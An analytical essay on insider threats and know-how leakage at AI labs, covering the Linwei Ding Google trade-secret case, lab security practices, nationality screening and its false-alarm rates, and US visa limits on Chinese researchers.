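How well these measures work depends on what leaves the lab. An employee might copy files, or hand over the credentials (passwords and access keys) that let an outsider log in as her. Over dinner, she might answer a contact's questions about a training run. She might also resign, join another lab and use what she remembers, which is usually legal if she avoids her old employer's trade secrets. The ratings below are judgments.

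| What leaves | Vetting | Need-to-know access | Logging | Device rules | Exit interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Some help | Strong, because fewer people can open them | Strong, if somebody reads the logs | Strong | Some help in getting copies back |
| Credentials | Some help | Limits what a stolen login can open | Strong | Strong, if logins work only on registered devices | Little, since the lab cancels her login anyway |
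| Answers to a contact | Some help | Some, because she can tell only what she knows | Little | Little | None |
| Memory taken to a new job | None | Some, because she has learned less | None | None | A reminder of her duties |

Need-to-know access is the only measure that reduces what employees remember when they leave lawfully, because it limits what they learn while employed. This restriction hampers everyone's work, including that of people who never leave. It also doesn't prevent employees from taking away skills they gained on their own projects. An engineer who learned to recognise a failing training run will still recognise one at her next employer.

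### Linwei Ding's notes

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential material to a personal account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he pasted material into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

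The documents Ding took described Google's own AI chips, its systems for linking other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. They covered the infrastructure for training models, and he isn't known to have taken data mixtures or training recipes.

Weeks after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. He later founded a company, Zhisuan, and pitched it to investors in Beijing in November 2023 while he still worked for Google.

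Google's security staff first noticed Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files during a trip. An investigator questioned him by video call on 8 December. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and swore in an affidavit that he had deleted everything confidential. The investigator then closed the case, according to The Wire China, which followed the trial.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google's security staff received a tip about his pitch in Beijing. They searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. They also checked camera footage and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

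Google already had most of the measures in the table. It logged file transfers, required registered devices, restricted network access for staff travelling in China, and had software to flag anyone whose badge and login were in different places. The logs were very useful for proving the theft but did little to prevent it, because nobody examined the relevant ones until an outsider gave them a reason to. By then, the record of Ding's first upload had been available for 19 months.

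Vetting wouldn't have helped much either, unless Google had repeated it. Ding started copying three years after he was hired, so a background check in 2019 would presumably have found nothing suspicious.

Prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. By February 2025 they had expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. A jury found him guilty of all 14 in January 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

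Ding's espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria threw them out in August because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stood. Chhabria had already written that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

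Prosecutors asked for Ding to serve nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus a day. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Both sides are appealing.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. Prosecutors, however, alleged that Ding had signed over a 7% stake in return for MiraclePlus's money.

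### Why the case is mostly about documents

Ding took material about cluster operation and internal tooling, the know-how that is hardest for departing employees to carry in their heads. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026) reports that a prosecutor told the jury Ding had stolen because he wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him.

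Ding's job search supports the same conclusion. From 2021 to early 2022, a recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One company thought he lacked experience in developing graphics chips. Another, which had seemed promising, worried that Google's systems were so self-contained that people who had worked on them might not adapt elsewhere. Groysberg's research on stock analysts gave banks reason for the same worry. In his Beijing pitch, Ding nevertheless presented himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system.

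Ding seems to have understood that the law treats files and memory differently. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell its software group about an internal Google library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge wasn't once they had left the job. He overstated the difference, since courts can also protect memorised secrets.

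The case is weak evidence that files alone are enough to catch up. Prosecutors argued that the documents let Ding skip large parts of the design work, but a defence expert told the jury that the documents wouldn't let anybody replicate Google's technology (Eslinger, 2026, *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told*). Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and his lawyers say that Zhisuan is defunct, so it may never become clear whether the files would have been enough.

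Criminal cases, like the civil suits, tend to make documents seem more important than they are, because an engineer who went to Beijing with only what they remembered would probably never appear in court.

### What advisers recommend and what labs do

Most advice to AI companies about insiders starts from a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights. The report describes 38 ways to attack and five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to states with large budgets. Attacks that rely on staff include bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

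RAND recommended that labs keep all copies of their model weights on a small number of monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. It also advised labs to set up insider-threat programmes, harden the software staff use to access models, and pay outsiders to try to break in.

A lab can protect model weights by limiting how fast data leaves its network, because the weights are very large files. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. With a low enough limit, copying it would take weeks, and somebody would have time to notice. The limit does not stop a researcher from revealing a training secret in a short conversation, and Leopold Aschenbrenner thought many of the important secrets could be explained that briefly.

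Anthropic and Google DeepMind both emphasize protecting model weights. When Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including approval by a second person for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. It also acknowledged that the standard didn't cover the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in 2025, uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well to guard the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

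Press reports suggest that OpenAI has gone further in limiting what its staff know. In October 2023, it was investing in insider-threat safeguards, mainly to protect unreleased weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also adopted "information tenting", in which only approved people may discuss a sensitive project. Staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague was approved before discussing it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, used fingerprint checks on certain rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections.

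Restricting who knew about the project behind o1 may have worked, if Buck is right that the project stayed secret for most of a year, but we don't know how hard rivals were trying to find out about it.

Google's practice was looser than these policies suggest, if Ding's lawyers were right. They told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted the actual trade secrets to people whose work required them. Both claims could be true, since the government called only 105 of the 1,255 documents trade secrets.

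### What compartments cost

Researchers often solve a problem because a colleague has seen it before. A lab of 100 researchers who may all discuss their work with each other has 4,950 possible pairs. Dividing the lab into five closed groups of 20 leaves only 950 of those pairs, or about 19%. Most of the lost pairs would never have had a useful conversation, but it's hard to know in advance which ones would.

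The groups will also repeat each other's mistakes. If secrecy keeps one group from asking its neighbours about the 16 dead ends in the earlier example, the group has to test them itself, at a cost of about $10 million. A rival would have saved the same amount by hiring one of the lab's staff who knew about them.

Compartments also damage transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. A new employee outside a compartment might not even learn that there is someone to ask.

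The leaders of the Manhattan Project also disagreed about how freely scientists should share information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on regular open seminars for the scientific staff at Los Alamos because he thought they would solve problems faster. Both men had a point. The scientists at Los Alamos built the bomb, but one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed much of the design to the Soviet Union.

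I̶would expect a good compromise to depend on how easily a secret fits into words.

A lab could restrict the exact data mixture or an unreleased method to a small group while letting everyone discuss failed runs and debugging. Those discussions build the judgment that rivals would like to hire researchers for, so the lab would be accepting that some of that judgment will leave with departing staff.

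### Screening by nationality

A harsher proposal is to keep Chinese citizens away from the most sensitive work. The case for it is that the Chinese state can pressure even loyal employees. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support intelligence work. Officials can also put pressure on relatives in China, and have reportedly restricted travel by the families of AI executives. An engineer in California might refuse a bribe but find it very hard to refuse a request that comes with a threat to her parents. A background check can't predict this, because she has done nothing wrong when the lab hires her.

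I find this the strongest argument for paying special attention to China.

However, nationality is only a rough guide to who is vulnerable. An American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. A rule based on nationality would also miss people who spy for money or belief. A ban on Soviet citizens at Los Alamos would not have kept out the Soviet spies Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British subject, or Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were both born in New York.

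American law restricts such screening as well. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, with an exception for jobs that have security requirements under a federal statute or executive order. A private lab can't create that exception for itself. Immigration law also protects citizens, refugees and most permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship status, but generally not people on temporary work visas. But employers must consider citizenship under the deemed-export rules, which treat sharing certain controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

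These laws can be hard to reconcile in practice. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs. SpaceX had cited export controls as the reason. The department dropped the case in 2025.

State espionage is an awkward subject inside labs too. Aschenbrenner claimed that after he raised security concerns, OpenAI's human resources staff told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI denied that those concerns led to his dismissal. A lab that treats any mention of state pressure as prejudice will have trouble protecting the employees most exposed to that pressure, because they need someone at work they can safely tell.

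Staff notice when their employer treats their country as an enemy. Yao Shunyu, who shares his name with Tencent's chief scientist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision to move. He is one person, and he was responding to public statements rather than a screening rule, but a rule would presumably offend more people.

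### How many innocent people a screen would flag

Nobody knows what share of staff pass secrets to China, so any calculation has to start with a guess. Suppose 600 of a lab's 2,000 technical staff are of Chinese origin. That is 30%, within the wide range that the contributor lists of OpenAI and Meta suggest. If one in 200 of them passes secrets, three are spies. Barring all 600 from sensitive work would stop those three but also exclude 597 innocent people.

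A lab could investigate the 600 instead. Assume generously that its investigators flag 80% of spies and only 5% of innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is

P = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of spies in the group, s is the share of spies whom the investigators flag, and f is the share of innocent people whom they flag.

| Assumed share of spies | Spies among 600 | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
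|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 200 | 3 | 2.4 | 30 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 50 | 12 | 9.6 | 29 | 25% |

About one in 17 people in the group would have to be spies for a flagged person to be as likely guilty as innocent. Public evidence doesn't suggest a rate close to that, although it doesn't include spies who go undetected.

If a flag leads to a short, private interview, a lab might reasonably accept 30 false alarms to find two spies who could copy its best model. Dismissing everyone flagged would be indefensible with that many false alarms.

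A lab could also monitor all its staff for suspicious behaviour, such as uploading hundreds of confidential documents to a personal account, which few innocent people do. If an alert for such uploads flagged half of the three spies and 0.5% of the innocent people in the same group, a third of those flagged would be spies. The alert would also work on an American-born thief. It would miss someone who passes on secrets only by talking, and a passport check would stop that person only by excluding everyone who holds the same passport.

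Matt Sheehan, who tracked Chinese-origin researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, told Nikkei Asia, in an article that KrASIA republished, that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that he finds it very difficult to imagine theft on a scale that matches that contribution. This is a good argument against driving them all out, but it is less persuasive against narrow limits on access, because most of the contribution would continue and one stolen model might be worth years of ordinary research.

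The calculation should also include people who leave because of the screen. If it drove away only 5% of the 600, the lab would lose 30 people. If a third of those joined Chinese companies, the screen would have sent China ten recruits while stopping at most three spies. The recruits could legally use most of what they remembered about frontier training, including the kind of judgment that's hardest to get from files.

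### What happened under the China Initiative

The United States has tried a broad campaign of this sort, though mostly at universities. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. The Wire China describes the initiative's cases against academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures.

For *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, published in MIT Technology Review, Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) assembled a database of 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted. The rest were not necessarily innocent, since some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad, out of reach of American courts.

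Many of the academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions and involved no allegation of theft. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021 after a jury failed to reach a verdict. The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, for lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme and for related tax offences. He took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

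The China Initiative frightened many researchers who were never accused. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 university researchers of Chinese descent. Among respondents, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Frightened people may have been more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving may stay. But work by some of the same researchers found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the initiative began, with about two-thirds going to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably account for some of that increase.

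Those who stayed may have become less productive. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the related investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Among more than 100,000 American scientists, those with Chinese collaborators fell behind those with collaborators elsewhere, especially after accounting for citations. Fear can't explain the whole gap, because losing a collaborator would hurt a biologist's output even if she felt safe.

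Staff at an AI lab are better paid than professors and depend less on federal grants, so the effects there could be smaller. They also have more employers to choose from. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei Asia that they were considering ByteDance and had heard a rumour that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing couldn't use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. If that was true, the student thought, it made more sense to go straight to a Chinese company.

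## US visa limits on Chinese students and researchers

A lab can limit what its Chinese staff learn, but the US government decides whether they can enter the country. Since 2020 it has barred some Chinese graduate students, threatened to revoke the visas of others, and tried to make foreign workers of every nationality more expensive to hire. If researchers take frontier know-how home with them, keeping them out could slow its spread. But it could also mean that people who would have spent their careers in the United States work in China instead. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many would have gone home and how much they would have learned in the United States first.

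### Students with military ties

Chinese students usually enter on F visas and visiting researchers on J visas. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, suspends entry on both for some Chinese graduate students and researchers. In it, he argued that China uses some of them as "non-traditional collectors" of American technology (*Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers*, Federal Register, 2020).

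The proclamation applies to people linked to an organisation that supports military-civil fusion, China's strategy of using civilian research to strengthen its armed forces. The link can be past or present funding, employment, study or research, according to the University of Massachusetts (2020). Undergraduates are exempt. The ban lasts until a president ends it, according to *Proclamation issued to restrict entry of certain Chinese nationals* (2020) by the immigration law firm BAL. President Biden left it in place.

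The government has not published a full list of the organisations it targets. Wikiwand's *Proclamation 10043* describes a 2021 survey of 310 students, in which most of those refused visas had studied at one of seven universities. The sample is small and the students presumably volunteered, but the result suggests that consular officers judge applicants largely by where they studied.

Ties to Chinese AI companies may now also count against visa applicants. In June 2026 the Defense Department updated its list of "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba and Baidu. Law and Border's *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that ties to a listed company may lead to the denial of an F or J visa, although some of these companies have few or no military contracts. Someone who had worked on Alibaba's Qwen models for a year might then be unable to start a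 doctorate at Stanford, and her American colleagues would lose the chance to learn what she knew about Qwen.

The proclamation doesn't cover work visas. An engineer with the same background could still join an American AI company, where she would probably learn much more about frontier training than a doctoral student would.

### The revocations of 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or studying critical fields. The party has about 100 million members, so a broad reading of "connections" could cover a large share of Chinese families.

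Two weeks later Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, as part of a trade truce. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, more than twice as many as were then in the country. That month the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas. The total is weak evidence of how far officials carried out Rubio's threat, because it covered all nationalities and the department attributed most of the revocations to crimes or overstays. A student choosing where to spend five years might still worry, since another announcement could revive the threat.

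### The H-1B fee and the lottery

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. It applied mainly to people hired from abroad. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that the fee didn't apply to existing visa holders, or to people already in the country whose change of status the government approved. A Chinese student who finished a doctorate at Berkeley and joined an American lab would usually have avoided it. If she had gone home first and then wanted to return, her employer would have had to pay.

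Trump extended the fee in September 2026 by a year, to 21 September 2027, but the government can't currently collect it. A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that it was an unauthorised tax, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. On 30 September a judge in California also blocked the agencies from enforcing the fee, including under the extension. He found that they had skipped required public consultation and failed to consider alternatives. He didn't decide whether the fee was a tax, according to the Justice Action Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

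The government has appealed both rulings. By late October, officials had begun approving petitions without the payment, as Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports. Employers may still have to pay later, because the government intends to collect the money if it wins its appeals, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*.

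A second proposal could affect AI companies' recruitment more. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for the roughly 85,000 H-1B visas that are subject to an annual cap. The fee would apply to first-time applicants who are already in the United States, so a company that hired the Berkeley graduate would have to pay it. Universities are exempt from the cap. The comment period closed on 24 September, and DHS had not issued a final rule by the time of the California decision.

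Demand for the capped visas exceeds supply, so the government holds a lottery. A rule dated 29 December 2025 replaced the purely random draw, according to the consulting firm Mercer (2026). Each application now gets one to four entries, depending on how the salary compares with others for the same occupation and area. When DHS proposed the change, it estimated that it would roughly double the chances of applicants at the top wage level, to 61%, and halve the chances of those at the bottom, to 15%.

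These H-1B rules are a poor way to stop researchers reaching frontier labs. The labs can easily offer top-level wages, and a $100,000 fee is small compared with the pay of the researchers they compete for. Some of those researchers can also use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no lottery. The rules could push researchers towards the richest labs, since a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher from Beijing might pay more in fees than in first-year salary. If China is the target, the rules are also poorly aimed, because Indians hold about 71% of H-1B visas.

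### Work during and after a degree

A DHS rule published in July 2026 would have admitted students for up to four years at a time instead of for as long as their studies lasted. Many American doctorates take five or six years, so the typical AI doctoral student would have had to apply for an extension before finishing. A Massachusetts judge struck the rule down on 16 November, as National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* reports.

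In August the agency that oversees student visas also restricted curricular practical training, a type of work permission, to training that every student on a degree must do, which excluded optional internships. Optional internships are often where doctoral students in AI learn how companies train models, so the restriction would have cut off some of the know-how that interests rival labs. It would also have made it harder for the labs to recruit those students. Another Massachusetts judge suspended the restriction on 17 November, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026).

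Neither ruling dealt with a third programme, optional practical training, which has let science and engineering graduates work for up to three years after a degree since 2016.

| Measure | Main people affected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion | In force, no end date |
| Revocations announced in May 2025 | Chinese students with party connections or in critical fields | Trump later promised to admit more |
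| $100,000 H-1B fee | Workers hired from abroad | Extended to September 2027, but two courts have blocked it |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | First-time applicants under the cap, including recent graduates | Proposed only |
| Wage-weighted lottery | Lower-paid applicants | In force |
| Four-year limit on stays | Students, especially on doctorates | A court has struck it down |
| Internship limits | Students seeking optional internships | A court has suspended them |

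### What the limits have changed

The State Department refused just under 2,000 visas under Proclamation 10043 in fiscal year 2021. Researchers at Georgetown University had estimated that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American science and engineering graduate programmes each year. The number of refusals probably understates the proclamation's effect, because some people who expected a refusal never applied. Consulates were also working at reduced capacity during the pandemic, so a single year's count is hard to interpret.

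Total enrolment is an even worse guide to the proclamation's effect, because it includes undergraduates, who are exempt. Open Doors, an annual census of foreign students, counted about 372,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2019/20 and 266,000 in 2024/25, a drop of 29%. Between 2019/20 and 2023/24, the number of Chinese undergraduates fell by 41%, from about 148,000 to 88,000, while the number of graduate students fell by only 10%, from about 137,000 to 123,000.

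Most of the decline must have had causes other than the proclamation. The pandemic, cost, fear of hostility and better Chinese universities are all plausible. The proclamation may still have held down the number of Chinese graduate students, since the number of Indian graduate students more than doubled over the same four years. But Indian students had their own reasons to come, so the comparison is imperfect.

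*Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 working paper by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, used career and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students with others as US-China tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019, the ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. In both cases, they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country.

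All of this happened before the pandemic and Proclamation 10043, so neither can be the cause. The move towards other English-speaking countries also suggests that better jobs in China were not the whole explanation. But the study measures the effect of political tension in general. The US government had shortened some Chinese graduate students' visas in 2018, the year the China Initiative began, and the results can't separate the effects of these measures from those of public hostility.

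Student arrivals in August 2025 were about 19% lower than a year earlier. Arrivals from China fell by about 12%, but arrivals from India fell by about 45%, even though Rubio had specifically threatened Chinese students. The State Department had paused new visa interviews for several weeks that spring, which left many applicants without an appointment. The pause probably did more to keep students away than the threat did, at least in the first academic term.

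The evidence on work visas comes largely from the government that imposed the restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) quotes a White House claim that the fee reduced requests to bring workers from abroad by nearly 97%. It also reports that lottery applications fell by nearly 40% after the lottery began weighting entries by wage. The first drop is so large that the fee must have been important. The second is harder to attribute because the fee and the new lottery applied in the same season. With 40% fewer applicants for the same number of places, the average applicant's chance would rise by two-thirds, so companies that could pay wages high enough for a heavily weighted entry benefited.

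Some of the people kept out have probably worked for American companies in other countries instead. The economist Britta Glennon compared companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers with those that didn't, as the supply of visas tightened in the 2000s. She found that the companies that relied heavily on these workers expanded abroad, particularly in China, India and Canada. A frontier lab today would be more likely to put a researcher in London or Zurich than in Beijing.

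To isolate the effect of Proclamation 10043, researchers would need to compare applicants from the universities it affects with similar applicants from other Chinese universities, before and after 2020. Both groups lived through the same pandemic and faced the same job market in China. Measuring the proclamation's effect on China would also require finding out where the refused applicants ended up.

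### When a ban would lower China's total

Suppose the United States is deciding whether to admit a group of Chinese students, a share r of whom would eventually return to China. Let h be the value to China of a researcher trained there, and k the value of the extra know-how a returnee brings. A returnee is then worth h + k to China.

If the United States admits the group, China gains r(h + k) for each person admitted. If it bars them and they all work in China, China gains h for each. A ban lowers China's total only if r(h + k) is greater than h, which means

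k > h(1 − r)/r

k must exceed 9h at the 10% return rate that Sheehan and Zhuang found over six years, so the average returnee would have to be worth more than ten home-trained researchers. k must exceed about 2.6h at The Economist's figure of 28% for conference authors with foreign graduate degrees.

The effect of a ban depends heavily on the return rate. Suppose k is 3h and the US admits 100 students. If 10% return, China gets ten people worth 4h each, or 40h, whereas a ban would give it 100h. If 28% return, China gets 112h, and a ban would reduce that by about a tenth.

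The formula assumes that everyone barred works in China, which the study by Flynn and colleagues gives good reason to doubt. If only a share q would work in China and the rest would settle elsewhere, the threshold falls to h(q − r)/r. The formula also leaves out America's loss of the people who would have stayed. If each of them is worth h to the United States, and America's loss matters as much as China's gain, the original threshold doubles. Doubling it would overstate America's loss if an equally good student from another country took the empty place.

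| Share who would return | Basic threshold for k | If 70% of those barred work in China | If the US loss counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9h | 6h | 18h |
| 28% | 2.6h | 1.5h | 5.1h |
| 50% | 1h | 0.4h | 2h |

The last column again assumes that everyone barred works in China. Some of those who go to Britain or Canada instead would later return to China with much of the same training, so the 70% column makes a ban look somewhat better than it would be.

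Averages also obscure the people who matter most. Suppose 100 students would each be worth h to China if they stayed home. If the US admits them, ten return, and nine of those bring back an extra h each. If the tenth ends up running pretraining at a leading Chinese lab and brings an extra 100h, the ten are worth 119h in total, and a ban would have lowered China's total to 100h. Nobody can identify that student when she applies for a visa at 22.

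Espionage could change the answer too. If 10% of students return, as before, and each returnee brings only an extra h, admission gives China 20h per 100 students, compared with 100h under a ban. Spying would have to be worth 80h to make up the difference. If one in 200 students were a spy, the rate assumed earlier for lab staff, each spy would have to be worth 160 home-trained researchers. Someone who copied the weights of the world's best model might well be worth that much, but a student who photographed a professor's notes would not.

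### Restrict, retain or screen

In 2020 the White House defended the proclamation by claiming it would end China's ability to use graduate students to steal technology. A better argument for it is based on China's shortage of chips. A country with many engineers and too little compute gains little from another home-trained engineer, so h is small, but it may gain a great deal from someone who can get more out of each training run. That would make k large compared with h, perhaps large enough to justify a ban even at fairly low return rates.

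Restricting student visas is a slow way to control frontier know-how. A student refused entry in 2026 would have finished her doctorate in about 2031 and reached a senior post at a lab some years later. The people who could carry today's methods to China already work in the labs, and a ban on new students would not affect them, except perhaps by making them feel unwelcome. Most of DeepSeek's staff trained in China, which is also a reason to doubt that h is small.

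Supporters of admitting and retaining researchers want to lower the return rate, r. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises the renewed fee and related measures as limits on hiring skilled foreigners. In the example with k at 3h, a ban cuts China's total from 112h to 100h, while reducing the return rate from 28% to 10% cuts it to 40h and keeps 90 of the 100 researchers in the United States. An obvious step would be to exempt AI researchers from the rule that limits any one country to about 7% of employment-based green cards and leaves many Chinese applicants waiting for years.

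A fair objection is that a visa can't make anyone stay, and someone who leaves after ten years at a frontier lab takes more know-how with her than a new graduate does. Wu Yonghui and Zhou Hao both went to Chinese companies after working on Gemini. For this extra know-how to outweigh the lower return rate in the example, though, those who left would have to bring more than 10h extra each, over three times as much as before. The return rate will also depend on China's pay offers and exit rules, which Washington doesn't control.

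Narrow screening is attractive because some applicants are more likely to return to China than others. The China Scholarship Council, a government body, generally requires the students it funds abroad to go back for at least two years. If all of them returned, r would be 1, and the formula would favour a ban for any k above zero. The United States would lose few future residents by refusing them, although its universities would lose several years of their work. A commitment to return, or recent work on a weapons project, is a much better reason to refuse a visa than Chinese nationality.

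Consular officers have little time and incomplete records, so they tend to judge applicants by the name of their university or employer. This catches harmless people and misses important ones. For example, Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, studied at Tsinghua, which is not one of the defence universities usually associated with Proclamation 10043. Officers could ask for more detail about an applicant's research and funding, as they already can in sensitive fields, but a student with an offer from Toronto may accept it rather than wait for a long check to finish.
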